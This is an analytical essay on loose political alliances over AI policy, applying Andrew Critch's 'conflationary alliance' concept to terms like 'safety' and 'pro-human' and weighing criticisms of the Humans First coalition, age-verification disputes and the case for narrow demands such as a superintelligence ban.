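Between 2008 and 2018, the AI researcher Andrew Critch asked about thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". Nearly all were sure they had it and valued it, but he counted 17 different things they were referring to, from introspection to the feeling of being awake. More than 80% of them seemed surprised to hear the other answers. Critch (2023), in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, uses "conflationary alliance" for a group that agrees something is important because its members use one word for different things. The more meanings the word has, the larger the group can be. Such a group tends to resist defining the word, because a definition would split it, and groups that resist successfully last longer.

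The interviews were informal and Critch reported them from memory, so they are weak evidence about consciousness, but the idea doesn't depend on them. He suggested that "safety" might be another such word, and Gage's guide supports this. The word means preventing extinction to AI safety advocates, preventing bias and discrimination to people who study AI ethics, and protecting children to much of the MAGA movement. Technology investors on the right see it as a disguise for rules that favour the biggest companies. "Accountability" can likewise mean testing models or breaking up the firms that make them.

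"Pro-human" may be even vaguer. An AI safety advocate can take it to mean that humans survive and stay in charge. A union can take it to mean that employers keep human workers, and Michael Toscano can take it to mean that nobody tries to replace the human person or the family. Dario Amodei, who wants AI partly because it could cure diseases, could also call himself pro-human.

This differs from the agreements that Cass Sunstein recommends, in which the parties settle on a result and know that they disagree about the reasons. The Pro-Human AI Declaration was negotiated face to face, so its drafters presumably knew where they differed. Someone who signs online because they like the slogan may not know that other signers have different reasons. The Statement on Superintelligence reduces this risk by defining its main term, but the definition helps only people who read it, and Joseph Gordon-Levitt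 seems to have had something else in mind when he signed.

The campaign for children's safety online shows that allies can split when they define their terms. The goal of "protecting children" united its members until someone proposed a way to do it. They agree that companies should answer for harming children. But according to Gage, some of them want companies to check users' ages, while civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation call that an identity checkpoint for the whole internet. Another objector, the Center for Democracy and Technology, signed a letter against age checks with Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that favours free markets.

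### Accusations from the right and the left

Critics on both sides say the alliance misleads its own members. On the right, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls Humans First a front for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and that paid for much early work on AI safety. The article accuses the group of astroturfing, or passing off a professional campaign as a grassroots one. Its evidence is mostly about the founders. Humans First was incorporated by two people who worked at the Center for AI Safety, which has received more than $12 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy. The group's website described a movement of "everyday people" and did not mention its founders, and its early Instagram posts mainly showed staff of similar organisations.

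The connection to the Center for AI Safety is real, and it is fair to complain that the group's website doesn't mention it. But an organiser disclosed it when Spitfire News asked about funding at the New York town hall in March 2026, and said the group had since become independent. By October conservatives were running the group, which would be unusual for a left-wing front, though an early backer can keep some influence after others take over.

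The Dossier's larger claim is that "safety" is a cover for censorship, but it gives no example of a political opinion that Humans First has asked anyone to suppress. It accepts that Bannon's and Glenn Beck's distrust of AI may well be genuine, and says that the alliance's organisers "harvested" those views instead of creating them. Most political organising draws on views people already hold. It becomes deceptive if the organisers have a goal that their recruits would reject and don't tell them about it.

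Spitfire, criticising the alliance from the left, objects to who would enforce the laws it supports. Democrats may vote for a bill to protect children from chatbots, but Trump's administration would enforce a federal law, and officials like Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, would enforce a state law. Spitfire reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, who co-sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, strongly hinted that its purpose was to keep children from information about transgender people. One Humans First organiser had praised her plan for AI. The group also supported a Florida bill that would have required a parent's permission before a child could use a companion chatbot. Companies would probably have had to check everyone's identity to comply, although nearly everybody at the town hall raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them.

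The replies addressed little of the criticism. McCoy said politics makes "weird bedfellows" and that he disagreed with some of his partners about almost everything else. This answers a charge of hypocrisy but not the point about enforcement. Joe Allen dismissed the objection to age checks as "bullshit". He also said he did not support Trump because of the president's record on AI, where he thought Trump had been wrong more than once.

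The objection that officials could misuse a law is easier to answer for some laws than for others. A rule against content that harms children lets an official decide what counts as harmful, and the official may decide that it includes advice for gay teenagers. A limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system leaves the same official much less room for interpretation. The complaint about lending credibility to allies is harder to answer. A progressive who appears beside Bannon to oppose superintelligence may make him look more reasonable on immigration too, whatever the bill says.

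### What disclosure and narrow demands can repair

Campaigners could disclose who founded and funds their group, and which reason for a ban motivates them. Miller could tell a conservative audience that he fears extinction most and that his concern for marriage is a further reason. Listeners could then decide how far to trust him, and would know that restricting companion apps would not satisfy him. Disclosure can also prepare a campaign's core supporters for allies with other motives. *You should come to the AI protest*, an invitation written for effective altruists, warned that some marchers would care about data centres' water use or never use AI, but said the march itself was for a conditional pause.

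Some conservatives will leave when a coalition discloses where its money came from. They might well have found out anyway, and the Dossier's article was damaging partly because it could present the founders as something it had uncovered. But disclosure doesn't correct false claims. If the large AI companies mostly don't want people to fall in love with their chatbots, a speaker who says they do is wrong even after naming every donor.

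A narrow demand, such as a ban on superintelligence, makes it easier for supporters to see when a policy falls short. Even someone who signed a petition for the ban because of chatbots can see that an age limit on chatbots doesn't meet the demand. A narrow demand also gives officials fewer powers to misuse, and it doesn't require anyone to endorse an ally's other opinions. But it can't give supporters the understanding that the LessWrong commenter wanted. Someone who joined to punish technology companies might sign, then object on learning that enforcement could mean foreign inspectors in American data centres or a limit on the chips that ordinary people may own.
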